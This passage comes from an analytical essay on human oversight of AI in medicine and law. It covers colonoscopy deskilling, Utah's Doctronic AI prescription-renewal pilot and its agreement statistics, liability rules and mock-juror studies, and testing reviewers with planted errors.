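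The study was observational, and AI was not the only thing that changed between the two periods. The centers performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The heavier workload may have left doctors tired or rushed. The patients may also have differed in ways other than age and sex.

The results with AI give another reason for doubt. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in about 25 percent of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. If the only change had been a loss of unaided skill, the AI should have made up for much of it. Perhaps it did, and the doctors had lost even more skill than the study suggests. But a heavier workload or healthier patients would explain the results at least as well, since either would lower detection rates both with and without AI.

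It is also unclear whether the doctors lost a skill. Three months is a short time to forget what an adenoma looks like after 2,000 examinations. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to mark something, and searched less actively on days without it. Regular days without AI might do more to correct that habit than a refresher course. A trial could separate these explanations if it introduced AI at different centers at randomly chosen times and kept the number of patients per doctor steady.

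### Trainees who never acquire the skill

The Polish doctors had learned to find adenomas without AI, but a trainee who has AI from the first day may never learn to do so. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*: people must take over when automation fails, but automation takes away the daily practice that would prepare them.

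The best experimental evidence on learning comes from a study in Turkey, in which Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high school students math practice with or without GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly than students without one, but did 17 percent worse on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. School math is very different from colonoscopy, and the experiment covered only a few lessons, but it suggests that the harm depends on how the AI helps, which a training program can control.

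A particular worry for oversight is that a weakness in the next generation of physicians might not show for ten years or more, because hospitals can still draw reviewers from those who trained without AI. Law firms have a similar problem, since junior lawyers learn to read cases partly by doing the research that AI now does. Some junior lawyers, as in Delaware, already check AI's citations.

### Engineering

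Engineering has no well-known equivalent of Charlotin's database, and public examples of AI errors in sealed drawings are hard to find. The misaligned dimensions in Case 24-2, the ethics opinion on an engineer who barely checked his AI-assisted plans, illustrate the risk but don't show how common such errors are.

This doesn't mean that engineers check better, because their mistakes are less likely to become public. A legal brief goes to an opponent who gains by exposing its mistakes, and the judge then describes them in a public document. When a contractor or a city's plan reviewer finds a wrong dimension, the engineer can usually fix it without a public ruling, and nobody has to ask whether AI was involved.

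### What a stricter credential could prevent

A harder bar exam would have prevented few of the court cases. Rollo and the two judges could all have recognized an invented quotation by comparing it with the cited source. Requiring lawyers to attach each cited page to their filings would address that failure directly, and a paralegal could do most of the work.

Workload explains Cigna's 1.2-second reviews better than a lack of medical knowledge does. Neither a board-certified specialist nor a newly licensed doctor can read a file in that time. The lawyer who received a brief at the last minute may also have had too little time to check it. Workload explains less in the Delaware case, where a well-staffed firm had assigned two people to check the citations and the lawyer who signed never confirmed the result.

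Stricter credentials could help more when overseers check but miss the problem. Testing trainees without AI before they qualify would identify those who never learned the task, and repeating the test later could identify those who had lost the skill. Setting a reliable pass mark would be harder. Over 200 unassisted colonoscopies, chance can move one doctor's detection rate by about 6 percentage points in either direction, as much as the drop in Poland. A clinic that uses AI for every patient also has no unassisted colonoscopies from which to calculate that rate.

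## What did Utah learn when doctors checked an AI that renews prescriptions?

Utah has published a count of how often physicians agreed with an AI before its decisions took effect. The AI belongs to Doctronic, a company that renews prescriptions online. Court and insurance records, by contrast, mostly show errors that a reviewer has already missed.

State and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, but a 2024 Utah law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy waive state rules for companies that want to test an AI. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms for Doctronic. Despite the title, the parties signed it in October 2025. Renewals began that December, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026), and the public heard about the program in January.

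A patient pays $4, proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The AI looks up her prescription in Surescripts, a national pharmacy network, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in her health. It then renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers her to a doctor. The program covers about 190 common drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The AI is not allowed to handle controlled substances, start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

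The state agreed not to treat any of this as unlicensed practice, and not to discipline a Doctronic clinician merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, as long as the clinician has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. The clinician's name can therefore appear on a prescription without the usual risk to their license, although injured patients can still sue.

### From checking every renewal to checking a sample

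The agreement has three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal decision before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians still review every decision, but only afterward. From then on, they review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

Other accounts give different thresholds. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts the first phase at 250 prescriptions in each drug class, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives the same figure. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a check of 10 percent of cases. The signed text applies the 250 to patients across the whole program and requires review of every decision in the second phase. The difference in the first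 phase is large, because the drug list has at least nine classes and 250 reviews in each would come to at least 2,250. The office's director can amend the plan in writing, so a later change may explain the discrepancies.

Even if physicians found nothing dangerous in 250 renewals, and would have recognized any danger, about 12 in every 1,000 renewals could still be dangerous. The state has said that the AI must prove consistently safe before the second phase begins. But the agreement only lists the rates that Doctronic must measure, such as how often the AI agrees with physicians, and sets no level that the AI must reach. The sampling in the third phase would not count as meaningful review under Utah's draft law.

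### The first five months

In May 2026, the state released results from the first five months, when a physician still had to approve every renewal. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the other 28 percent to a physician. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91 percent of the time. In the other 9 percent, the physician wanted more information, such as a confirmatory lab result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician then reviewed those cases.

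| Per 1,000 requests (calculated from the published percentages) | Number |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 720 |
| – first physician agreed | 655 |
| – first physician wanted more information, second approved | 43 |
| – neither physician approved | 22 |
| AI escalated to a physician | 280 |
| – physician agreed with the escalation | 193 |
| – physician thought it overly cautious | 87 |

The 97 percent agreement that Doctronic publicly cites combines the 655 renewals the first physician approved with the 43 that only the second approved. Because the second physician saw only disputed cases, a second opinion could only raise the approval rate. Suppose the second physician had read all 720 and had also wanted more information in 9 percent of them. Both would have had doubts about the same 3 percent, so at least one would have objected in 15 percent, and both would have approved only 85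 percent. With the same doctors and files, the rate could therefore be 85 percent if both must approve, 91 percent if only the first physician's decision counts, or 97 percent if either approval is enough.

In about two thirds of the disputed cases, the second physician disagreed with the first. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, the AI office's slides for the medical licensing board, reasonably points out that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. An AI can't match every doctor if the doctors differ. But the second physician's approval doesn't show that the first was wrong to object. If one doctor wants a blood test and a colleague doesn't think it's needed, neither knows what the test would have found.

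The state has also cited a figure of more than 99 percent agreement, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). The figure appears to come from a company study in Doctronic's application, in which the AI's treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2 percent of 500 urgent-care visits. Urgent care is mostly for new complaints, so the study is weak evidence about renewing a drug that someone has taken for years.

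### Why agreement doesn't measure error-catching

Let *p*, *h* and *f* stand for the same rates as before, with *p* covering only the renewals that the AI recommends and a request for more information counting as an override. The share that physicians approve is

(1 − p) × (1 − f) + p × (1 − h)

Utah's data give an overall approval rate of 91 percent, which is one equation with three unknowns. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 recommended renewals are unsafe. Physicians would approve 910 if they questioned all 40 and 50 safe ones, or if they questioned only 4 of the 40 and 86 safe ones. The hit rate would be 100 percent in the first case and 10 percent in the second, but the published figures would be identical.

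The state could measure the hit rate by mixing known errors in with the real requests, as a hospital could when choosing its reviewers.

Harm to patients would be another sign of missed errors, and the agreement requires Doctronic to report any harm it learns of. After about three months, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the state's web page on the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. This is some reassurance about gross errors, but a dose that no longer suits a patient may cause harm slowly, and she may never connect that harm with the renewal.

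The physicians in the five-month data also worked for Doctronic, which hopes to move on to renewing prescriptions without waiting for a doctor. Nothing suggests that they slanted their judgments, and they objected to 9 percent of the AI's recommendations. Still, the company supplied both the reviews and the analysis of how risky the disagreements were. None of the cases it reported was rated worse than "minor-to-moderate risk".

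The reviewers' employer matters most for the 31 percent of escalations that they judged overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a physician who co-founded Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medications based on those judgments. If the reviewers are too lenient, tuning would build their leniency into the software, where it would remain after they stopped checking every case. The AI office wrote in its data sheet that it welcomes overcaution in a new system and isn't rushing to reduce it.

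### The figures through September

On October 22, the Utah public radio station KUER published data for January through September that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained. Nonalgorithmic reports that patients made 2,317 requests and that the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter, compared with 72 percent in the earlier data. The two percentages probably have different denominators, since some people may have asked for a drug that isn't on the list, failed the identity check or given up partway.

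In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI over safety. These are the best evidence in the pilot that the review helped, because under full automation the AI could have sent those prescriptions to a pharmacy. But they don't show what share of unsafe renewals the physicians caught, since that also depends on how many they missed. The share would be half if they missed another 13 and a tenth if they missed 117.

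If the 13 came from about 600 reviewed renewals, the rate was roughly 2 percent. At that rate, two physicians would have questioned about 20 of every 1,000 automatic renewals. The monthly sample planned for the third phase would include one or two of those 20, after the pharmacy had received the prescription.

In March, Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, pointed out that nobody planned an independent evaluation, according to a summary of *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The state began one that spring and later named Mello to an advisory group on AI in health care. By November, ten volunteer clinicians were reviewing the company's figures. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that Utah is using outside evaluators as it expands its pilots. Outsiders have less reason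 to favor the company, but if they read only the AI's records, they will be no better able than the company's doctors to notice what the AI failed to ask.

### Who was entitled to judge the program?

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked the AI office to suspend the pilot immediately, pending further discussion. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that it had learned of the program only after the launch. It argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, because someone has to adjust doses, watch for side effects and new interactions, and make sure the drug still works. Otherwise, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board wanted people with medical backgrounds to review such proposals before they start, and alleged that "AI or other financial motivations" had overridden the duty to protect patients.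 It also offered to help the office find safe ways to use AI in medicine.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that the legislature had created the AI office to run this kind of test. Several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before it began, and the state had adopted many of their suggestions. A physician was approving every renewal, so the officials considered the pilot "already operating safely at the standard of care". They said they could change or cancel it if that stopped being true. They denied any financial interest, described the board's role as advisory, and invited it to examine the data and future proposals. They also objected that board members had written their letter outside a public meeting. The board unanimously ratified the letter at a public meeting on May 21,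 according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026).

The state seems to have the better case on standing, because the legislature gave the AI office the power to waive rules and the board only advises. Public Citizen, a consumer group, replied that the office is not a medical licensing authority and should defer to the board on patient safety (Public Citizen (2026)), but that is an argument about how the state should use its power. The federal Food and Drug Administration might also have a claim to judge the program, but it has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

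It is harder to say who could spot the dangers. Five AI specialists oversee the program, none of them doctors, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Licensed physicians and pharmacists vetted the drug list before the launch and had the state remove several medicines. But after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards criticized the remaining list, the AI office proposed dropping flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and adding safeguards for several others. The critics had evidently found risks that the first reviewers missed. This supports consulting the boards early, but it doesn't support relying on credentials alone, since the first reviewers were licensed too.

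Both letters also leave something out. The board cited no harmed patient, and it described how refills should be handled rather than how they often are. In ordinary practice, a covering doctor often approves them from a queue without looking closely at recent tests, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), although the office acknowledges that national data are limited. The state treated a physician's approval as proof of safety, but the pilot had not measured which errors physicians catch. The state's assurance also applied only to the first phase, and the board's objection is stronger once doctors no longer approve renewals in advance.

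Relations have since improved. The two sides formed a joint working group, and the AI office asked the board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals.

### What neither the AI nor the doctor could see

Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received. According to the AI office's May 6 memorandum, Surescripts may lack lab results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses, allergic reactions and notes from recent visits, including a note that a doctor has stopped the drug. The AI can ask the patient, but she may not know or may leave something out, as the board's chair, Alan Smith, pointed out at the May meeting.

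Suppose a woman takes metformin for diabetes and her kidneys have begun to fail without symptoms. She answers every question honestly, and her refills are regular. The AI recommends renewal, and the reviewing physician approves it based on the information the AI gathered. A blood test in her own doctor's files would have changed the decision. Utah's statistics would count this case as an agreement, so an error that neither the AI nor the physician could see would make the AI look better. Having a licensed physician review the case helps only if the physician asks for the test, as some of the reviewers did.

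The office considered three responses. It could bar renewals unless Doctronic had retrieved the patient's medical record or the patient had agreed to a free video appointment. It could require Doctronic to recommend one of these steps and record the reason if the patient declined, or it could leave the pilot unchanged. It chose to require the recommendation, partly because about 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider and a strict rule might shut out the people who most need an easier way to get their medicine. Skipping medication also does harm, and pharmacists and telehealth doctors already renew drugs without full records.

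The office admits that past records matter most for long-term illness. It argues that the strict rule would add little safety because the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine lab monitoring. That doesn't fit the list in the agreement, which includes metformin and the thyroid drug levothyroxine. The memorandum mentions kidney tests as relevant to metformin, and Nonalgorithmic notes that levothyroxine needs blood tests for safe use. The office proposed requiring current lab results for three drugs that prevent blood clots and for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, but not for metformin or levothyroxine.

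## Does holding the license holder liable improve the checking?

Utah agreed not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on Doctronic's automated renewals. In doing so, it gave up one of the main reasons for putting a licensed person's name on a decision, which is that the person who approves a harmful decision ordinarily has to answer for it.

### Someone who has to answer

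Liability is the strongest argument for credentials that doesn't depend on how many errors their holders catch. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), a medical license attaches to an individual, whom the authorities can test, punish and question about her decisions. The essay contrasts this with a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group, under which a state could license a company to diagnose and prescribe through AI. The state could fine the company or withdraw its license, but software would make the medical decisions, and the company's medical director, a physician, would carry no "per-se professional liability" for them.

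Even if a physician catches no more of an AI's errors than a clerk would, a patient injured by an error the physician approved has someone to ask for an explanation and compensation, and the licensing board can stop the physician from approving anything else. But these benefits come after the error, and a company could probably pay more compensation. The argument that liability improves the checking itself depends on deterrence, since a physician with something to lose has a reason to take care.

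How strong that reason is depends on how likely she is to be held to account. For the threat to weigh as much with her as the harm weighs with the patient, the penalty has to be

penalty = harm ÷ probability that a missed error leads to a successful claim

Patients appealed about 12 percent of the refusals that Medicare Advantage insurers issued in 2023. If they appeal wrong refusals at the same rate and always win, the penalty for each one caught would have to be about eight times the harm it caused, to make up for those that go unchallenged. The penalty for citing an invented court case could be much closer to the harm, because the opposing lawyer has a strong reason to look the case up. So liability probably deters best where someone else is already looking for mistakes.

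### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish gave a well-known reply to arguments of this kind. She argued in 2019 that in an automated system, the nearest human operator often absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She called this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She used the term for people who had little real control over what happened.

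One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots stalled the plane. Automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude and then returned control to them in an emergency, but many accounts blamed the pilots.

Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, describes a wrongful death case in Alabama involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its license agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. A clause like that moves liability to doctors without giving them a better way to find the software's errors.

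Elish's reply doesn't excuse every overseer. The Delaware lawyer who filed false quotations could have checked them against the original decisions, so blaming him seems fair. Her reply applies much better to a physician who has 36 seconds per output, or one who approves a renewal without knowing about a lab result the AI never retrieved. Punishing such a physician may satisfy the public, but the physician can't hire more reviewers or connect the software to the lab. If the penalty falls only on the physician, the people who could do those things have less reason to.

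### How mock jurors judge a missed bleed

Most malpractice cases settle out of court or take years, as Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes, so researchers often study invented cases. Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and colleagues asked members of the public to act as jurors. In their first experiment, described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), some participants read about a radiologist who missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used an AI, whether the AI had found the bleed, and whether participants learned how often the AI was wrong.

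Nonalgorithmic reports that 652 adults read this case. The share who sided against the radiologist was 56.3 percent when no AI was involved and 72.9 percent when an AI had flagged the bleed.

The second experiment in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* again used a correct AI flag but varied how the radiologist worked. In one version, she read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, she read it without the AI and then again with its feedback. She concluded each time that there was no bleeding, and the patient suffered permanent brain damage after receiving a drug that made the bleeding worse. Of the 142 people who read the first version, 106 decided that she had not met her duty of care, compared with 74 of the 140 who read the second.

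| What the mock jurors read | Sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| *First experiment* | |
| No AI | 56% |
| AI flagged the bleed | 73% |
| AI flagged the bleed, but half of its flags are false alarms | 49% |
| AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | 33% |
| *Second experiment* | |
| AI flagged the bleed; radiologist read the scan once, afterward | 75% |
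| AI flagged the bleed; radiologist read the scan before and after | 53% |

The first experiment had five versions, with about 130 people in each if the groups were equal. The increase from 56 to 73 percent is too large to attribute to chance, but chance could explain the gaps between 49, 50 and 56 percent. Participants also read the case online, whereas real jurors hear opposing experts and deliberate.

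It is a little strange that participants who knew the AI's false-alarm rate were no harsher on the radiologist than those who read about no AI. If 10 percent of such patients have a bleed and half of the AI's flags are right, a flagged patient is five times as likely as the average patient to be bleeding, so the radiologist has good reason to look again. Participants may have taken "half are false alarms" to mean that the AI was useless. Bernstein's own explanation is that people often assume AI gets everything right, and sympathize more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they learn otherwise.

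The second experiment is less encouraging than it looks. The radiologist in the story missed the bleed both times, so the extra reading protected her but did nothing for the patient. Participants probably gave her credit for looking twice. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports the suggestion that a single reading may look like passive deference to the machine, but that can't be quite right, because she rejected the AI's flag. Reading first may reduce deference to wrong advice, as Xu's experiment on skin conditions suggested, but jurors who reward the procedure aren't measuring that effect. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a second reading would help a radiologist's defense when the AI has missed the problem too.

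### The incentive to agree with the AI

A radiologist who has seen these results may think a scan looks normal when the AI has flagged it. If she overrules the AI and is wrong, about 73 percent of jurors may side against her. Grayson Baird, who worked on both experiments, said in Penn State's account, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." If she accepts the flag and it is a false alarm, the patient has further tests, or a stroke patient may go without a drug that would have helped. Bernstein's experiments didn't test how jurors would judge that, but a lawsuit seems less likely, and she could point out that the AI had flagged the scan.

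An AI's failure to flag a bleed may protect a radiologist who also misses it. Half of the participants sided against the radiologist when the AI had missed the bleed too, compared with 73 percent when the AI had caught it, although the injury and the radiologist's mistake were the same. Half is still a large share, so she has a reason to look for bleeds that the AI missed, but jurors give her a stronger reason to accept its flags.

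Some of this pressure is useful, since the threat of liability may save lives by making the license holder hesitate before she dismisses a correct flag. But the same threat discourages her from disagreeing with the AI, which is the only way she can catch a false alarm.

Other experiments suggest that accepting an AI's advice protects a physician even when the advice turns out badly. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 US adults a case in which a physician accepted or rejected an AI's advice and the patient was harmed. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. In their version, an AI recommended either a standard or a nonstandard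 dose of chemotherapy, and participants rated from 1 to 7 to what extent other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

In all three groups, a physician who accepted standard advice scored higher than one who rejected it. But rejecting standard advice also means departing from standard care, so a more informative comparison holds the treatment constant. Among US adults, a physician who gave the standard dose scored 5.45 if the AI had recommended it and 5.03 if it hadn't. One who gave the nonstandard dose scored 5.16 if the AI had recommended it and 4.74 if it hadn't. With either dose, the AI's agreement raised the score by about 0.4 points for the same injury.

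The German physicians' ratings matter because German courts appoint medical experts whose opinions often decide a case. The physicians rated the nonstandard dose about 0.8 points higher when the AI had recommended it, but the AI's support made no clear difference for the standard dose. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not hold back the use of AI. The finding is less encouraging for oversight, because a physician who follows the AI's advice gets some protection even when that advice is harmful.

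### Liability rules now on the table

Under Utah's November draft, using an AI or declining to use one would not by itself breach the standard of care. If a clinician acts on an output that turns out to be wrong, a court would presume that she met the standard, as long as the system showed nothing that could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient's lawyer could overturn the presumption by proving that a reasonable provider would have caught the error. The hospital and the developer would not get this protection, including for how they chose, set up or monitored the system.

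This answers Elish's objection quite well, since it excuses the clinician for errors she couldn't see and leaves the companies open to liability. But it doesn't settle what a reasonable provider would have caught, and jurors who already know about the error may think it was obvious. Experiments could help them judge. In experiments, clinicians caught about two thirds of the AI's errors on knee scans and one third on skin questions. A court needn't accept what most doctors do as good enough, but a jury should know if most of them would have missed the same error.

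As Nonalgorithmic describes the draft, the presumption covers a clinician who follows a wrong output but not one who overrides a right one. Mock jurors already treat the clinician who overrides more harshly, so the rule could strengthen the incentive to agree with the AI.

Systems that act before a clinician has reviewed the output would come under a stricter rule. Patients could sue whoever controls such a system for malpractice, as they could a health care provider. The developer would count as a controller, and so would anyone else with the power, on paper or in practice, to set up, limit or switch off the system. Each controller could have to pay the patient's whole award, and no agreement with the state could waive malpractice liability. A hospital that configures an autonomous system might count as a controller, which would give it a reason to test the software before relying on it.

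The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, published a liability brief on October 29. It would divide responsibility according to "each party's authority, access to information, and ability to prevent or mitigate harm." Developers would be responsible for what they build, hospitals for where and how they use it, and physicians for the clinical judgment they can meaningfully exercise. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the brief also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which make one party cover another's losses.

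According to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), the argument behind it is that physicians shouldn't have to prevent AI from harming patients when so much is outside their control. Elish makes a similar point, but this argument comes from an organization whose members would pay less.

In November, the AMA went further and called for laws to protect physicians when an AI they used as intended injures a patient. According to Bettelheim, the AMA also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose performance data, and hospitals and insurers to be responsible for harm from products they require physicians to use. If "as intended" includes a proper check, a careless physician would still be liable, but if it only means using the product for its approved purpose, such a law would remove a reason to check.

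California's AB 2575, which Governor Newsom vetoed on September 30, would have barred retaliation against clinicians who override software. A separate provision would have limited defendants' ability to argue that a clinician should have overridden the software. Newsom objected that the state's Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards. He didn't mention the liability provision in his veto message, as Nonalgorithmic points out, so the veto is poor evidence that he opposed it.

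### How large can the penalty be?

A company can also make itself liable by contract, by pledging a sum to its client as a penalty. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) models how large such a penalty can be while still keeping human oversight real. This penalty is different from damages against an individual reviewer.

Suppose a company sells AI-drafted reports and promises that capable experts stand behind them. The client can't tell from a report whether this is true. A pledge to pay if the report fails makes the promise more believable, because a company without capable experts would have to pay more often. To compensate the client fully on average, the pledge must be at least *v*/θ, where *v* is the value the client loses if the report fails and θ is the probability that the client can prove the failure. The pledge also can't exceed what the company can pay or what courts will enforce.

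If $10,000 is at stake and the client can prove 85 percent of failures, the pledge must be at least about $11,800. In the model, failures are harder to prove when the person checking the work relies on the same AI that produced it, because the work and the check may contain the same mistake. If the client can then prove only 51 percent of failures, the minimum pledge rises to about $19,600.

American courts, as Bauer reads the law, enforce only compensation for the actual loss. Proof is never certain, so the minimum pledge is always larger than the loss, and no pledge in the model can do its job in the United States. Since 2015, English courts have been able to enforce more if a clause protects a legitimate interest. Bauer makes three assumptions about what they will do:

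1. A court that recognizes an interest in keeping capable human experts enforces the pledge up to a fixed maximum. Otherwise, it enforces only compensation.
2. A court recognizes that interest only if such a pledge would really distinguish capable companies from the rest, given how much people expect courts to enforce.
3. Cases differ in how easily clients can prove failures, but proof is never certain.

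The law then becomes partly self-fulfilling. Let *m* be the multiple of the loss that people expect courts to enforce, F(m) the share of cases in which that multiple is large enough, and λ the most that courts would add to compensation. The multiple that courts then enforce on average is

1 + λ × F(m)

For England, Bauer sets λ at 3. If people expect damages of more than 1.77 times the loss, their expectations rise toward four times the loss. If they expect less, their expectations fall back to compensation alone. If insurers stop covering AI work for long enough that companies can't pay 1.77 times the loss, the higher penalties disappear and don't return when coverage resumes.

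A computer has checked the central logical steps, so the doubts concern the assumptions, of which the second seems the weakest. A judge might value human oversight because a statute requires it, without asking whether the clause would help clients pick a supplier. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, knows of no court that has recognized the interest. Companies may also be able to avoid the limit by drafting the promise as an ordinary duty instead of a penalty. The model excludes work that someone can check definitively. It predicts what companies will do from their financial interests and contains no observations of people checking an AI. Bauer took its numbers from legal sources and an earlier model instead of estimating them from data.

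### Does the threat change how people check?

There is little direct evidence. Bernstein's and Tacconelli's participants judged an imaginary doctor, so their answers show what a real doctor might fear, but not how she responds to that fear.

The flight-simulator experiment by Mosier, Skitka and Heers came closer to testing liability. It failed to make the pilots more careful, but they faced no lawsuit or threat to their licenses, so a stronger threat might have worked. Lawyers do face real sanctions, but Charlotin credits the recent fall in new cases mostly to better AI.

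Research on malpractice without AI suggests that liability may lead doctors to do more without measurably helping patients. The economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied the US military health system, where active-duty patients treated at military hospitals could not sue for negligent care but their family members could. They found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduced hospital spending by about 5 percent, with no measurable harm to patients. Physicians who check an AI might respond to liability in the same way, by ordering another scan whenever it flags something.

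Researchers could test whether liability improves checking by giving physicians the same mix of right and wrong AI outputs and telling a random half that they would have to defend their decisions before a licensing board. The researchers would need to count both the errors physicians caught and the correct outputs they wrongly changed, because fear might lead reviewers to override the AI more often without making them better at telling when it is wrong.

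## Who should have the authority to approve or overrule an AI?

A sign-off rule tends to give the same person four kinds of authority: approving or rejecting the AI's output in a single case, stopping the system altogether, setting limits on what it may do, and answering for its mistakes. Each could be given to a different person, and a professional license is a better qualification for some than for others.

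### The four powers

A hospital might use an AI to flag bleeding in the brain on head CT scans. A reviewer who approves or rejects its result for one patient must at least be able to read the scan. A medical license is good evidence of that ability, but not of how many of the AI's errors the reviewer will catch.

Stopping the system requires a different kind of knowledge. If an AI is wrong 1 percent of the time, a radiologist who reviews 50 scans a day will see about one AI error every two days. If a software update doubles that rate, she will see about one a day, and she may not catch them all. She could easily work for months without suspecting anything. A hospital employee with confirmed results for 10,000 scans would find about 200 errors instead of 100, and could recognize the problem with some knowledge of statistics and no medical license.

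A nurse or technician may be the first to notice an obvious failure, such as results attached to the wrong patients. It makes sense to let either of them suspend the software until someone can investigate. A needless suspension does little harm as long as the radiologists can still read scans unaided, which is one more reason to keep them in practice.

Limits on the AI include which patients it may assess and how suspicious a scan must look before it flags it. A lower threshold catches more bleeds but raises more false alarms. Physicians know what happens to a patient with an untreated bleed, and statisticians can estimate how many extra false alarms would come with each additional bleed caught. Whether catching more bleeds justifies the extra false alarms is partly a question of values, and patients have as much standing to answer it as physicians or statisticians. Physicians may also gain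 from narrow limits and software companies from broad ones, so neither should set them alone.

A license makes a specific professional answerable for harm, because a board can discipline her. But it seems fair to hold her responsible only for errors she had the time and evidence to catch, and to hold the hospital or developer responsible for the rest.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

If the authority to approve or overrule an AI depends on the ability to catch its errors, someone has to measure that ability, and ordinary records contain too few errors to do it well. An AI with a 1 percent error rate makes about ten errors in 1,000 cases. If a hospital's reviewer catches six of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for her true hit rate runs from about 26 to 88 percent, so the hospital can't tell whether she catches most of the AI's errors. The hospital would also have to learn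 about the four she missed, probably from patients who got worse.

Airports solved much the same problem by testing screeners with planted images of weapons. Few passengers carry guns, so a screener's ordinary record is almost no guide to whether she would spot one. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags during ordinary shifts. The screener marks anything suspicious and then learns whether the weapon was fictitious. Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger found in 2005 that this can give reliable scores for individual screeners, but only with a large library of images and results pooled over a long period.

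Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez analyzed four months of records of screeners' responses to the planted weapons. They found that detection got worse during long shifts with many bags per minute, and that the decline began within the first ten minutes of those shifts. A hospital could use the same method to find out how many scans an hour its reviewers can handle.

Frequent tests might even improve detection. In experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers missed 7 percent of targets that appeared in half the images, but 30 percent of targets that appeared in only 1 percent. Short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people miss fewer when targets became rare again. The practice made them more willing to report a target rather than better at seeing one, so it may also cause more false alarms. These were laboratory experiments, and planted errors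 may not have the same effect on people who see them every day for years.

Britain's national breast screening program uses a separate test, called PERFORMS, to assess its readers. They regularly read sets of 60 difficult mammograms with known outcomes and see how they compare with their colleagues. Yan Chen and colleagues found that scores on these sets correlated with readers' results in real screening, though not strongly. A low score therefore justifies looking more closely at a reader's work, but not ending their career.

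A hospital could test reviewers in the same way, using a set of its own AI's known errors and correct results. If the set contained 50 errors, the hospital might require reviewers to catch at least 35. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of such errors on average would then pass about 97 percent of the time, and one who catches 60 percent would fail about 90 percent of the time.

Planted errors have drawbacks, though these seem less serious than having no measurement at all. They take up reviewers' time, and if they appear more often than real errors, they may keep reviewers unusually alert and make their hit rate look too high. A hospital that plants errors in live work also has to make sure a fictitious bleed can't reach a real patient's chart.

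### Five arrangements for the same brain-scan AI

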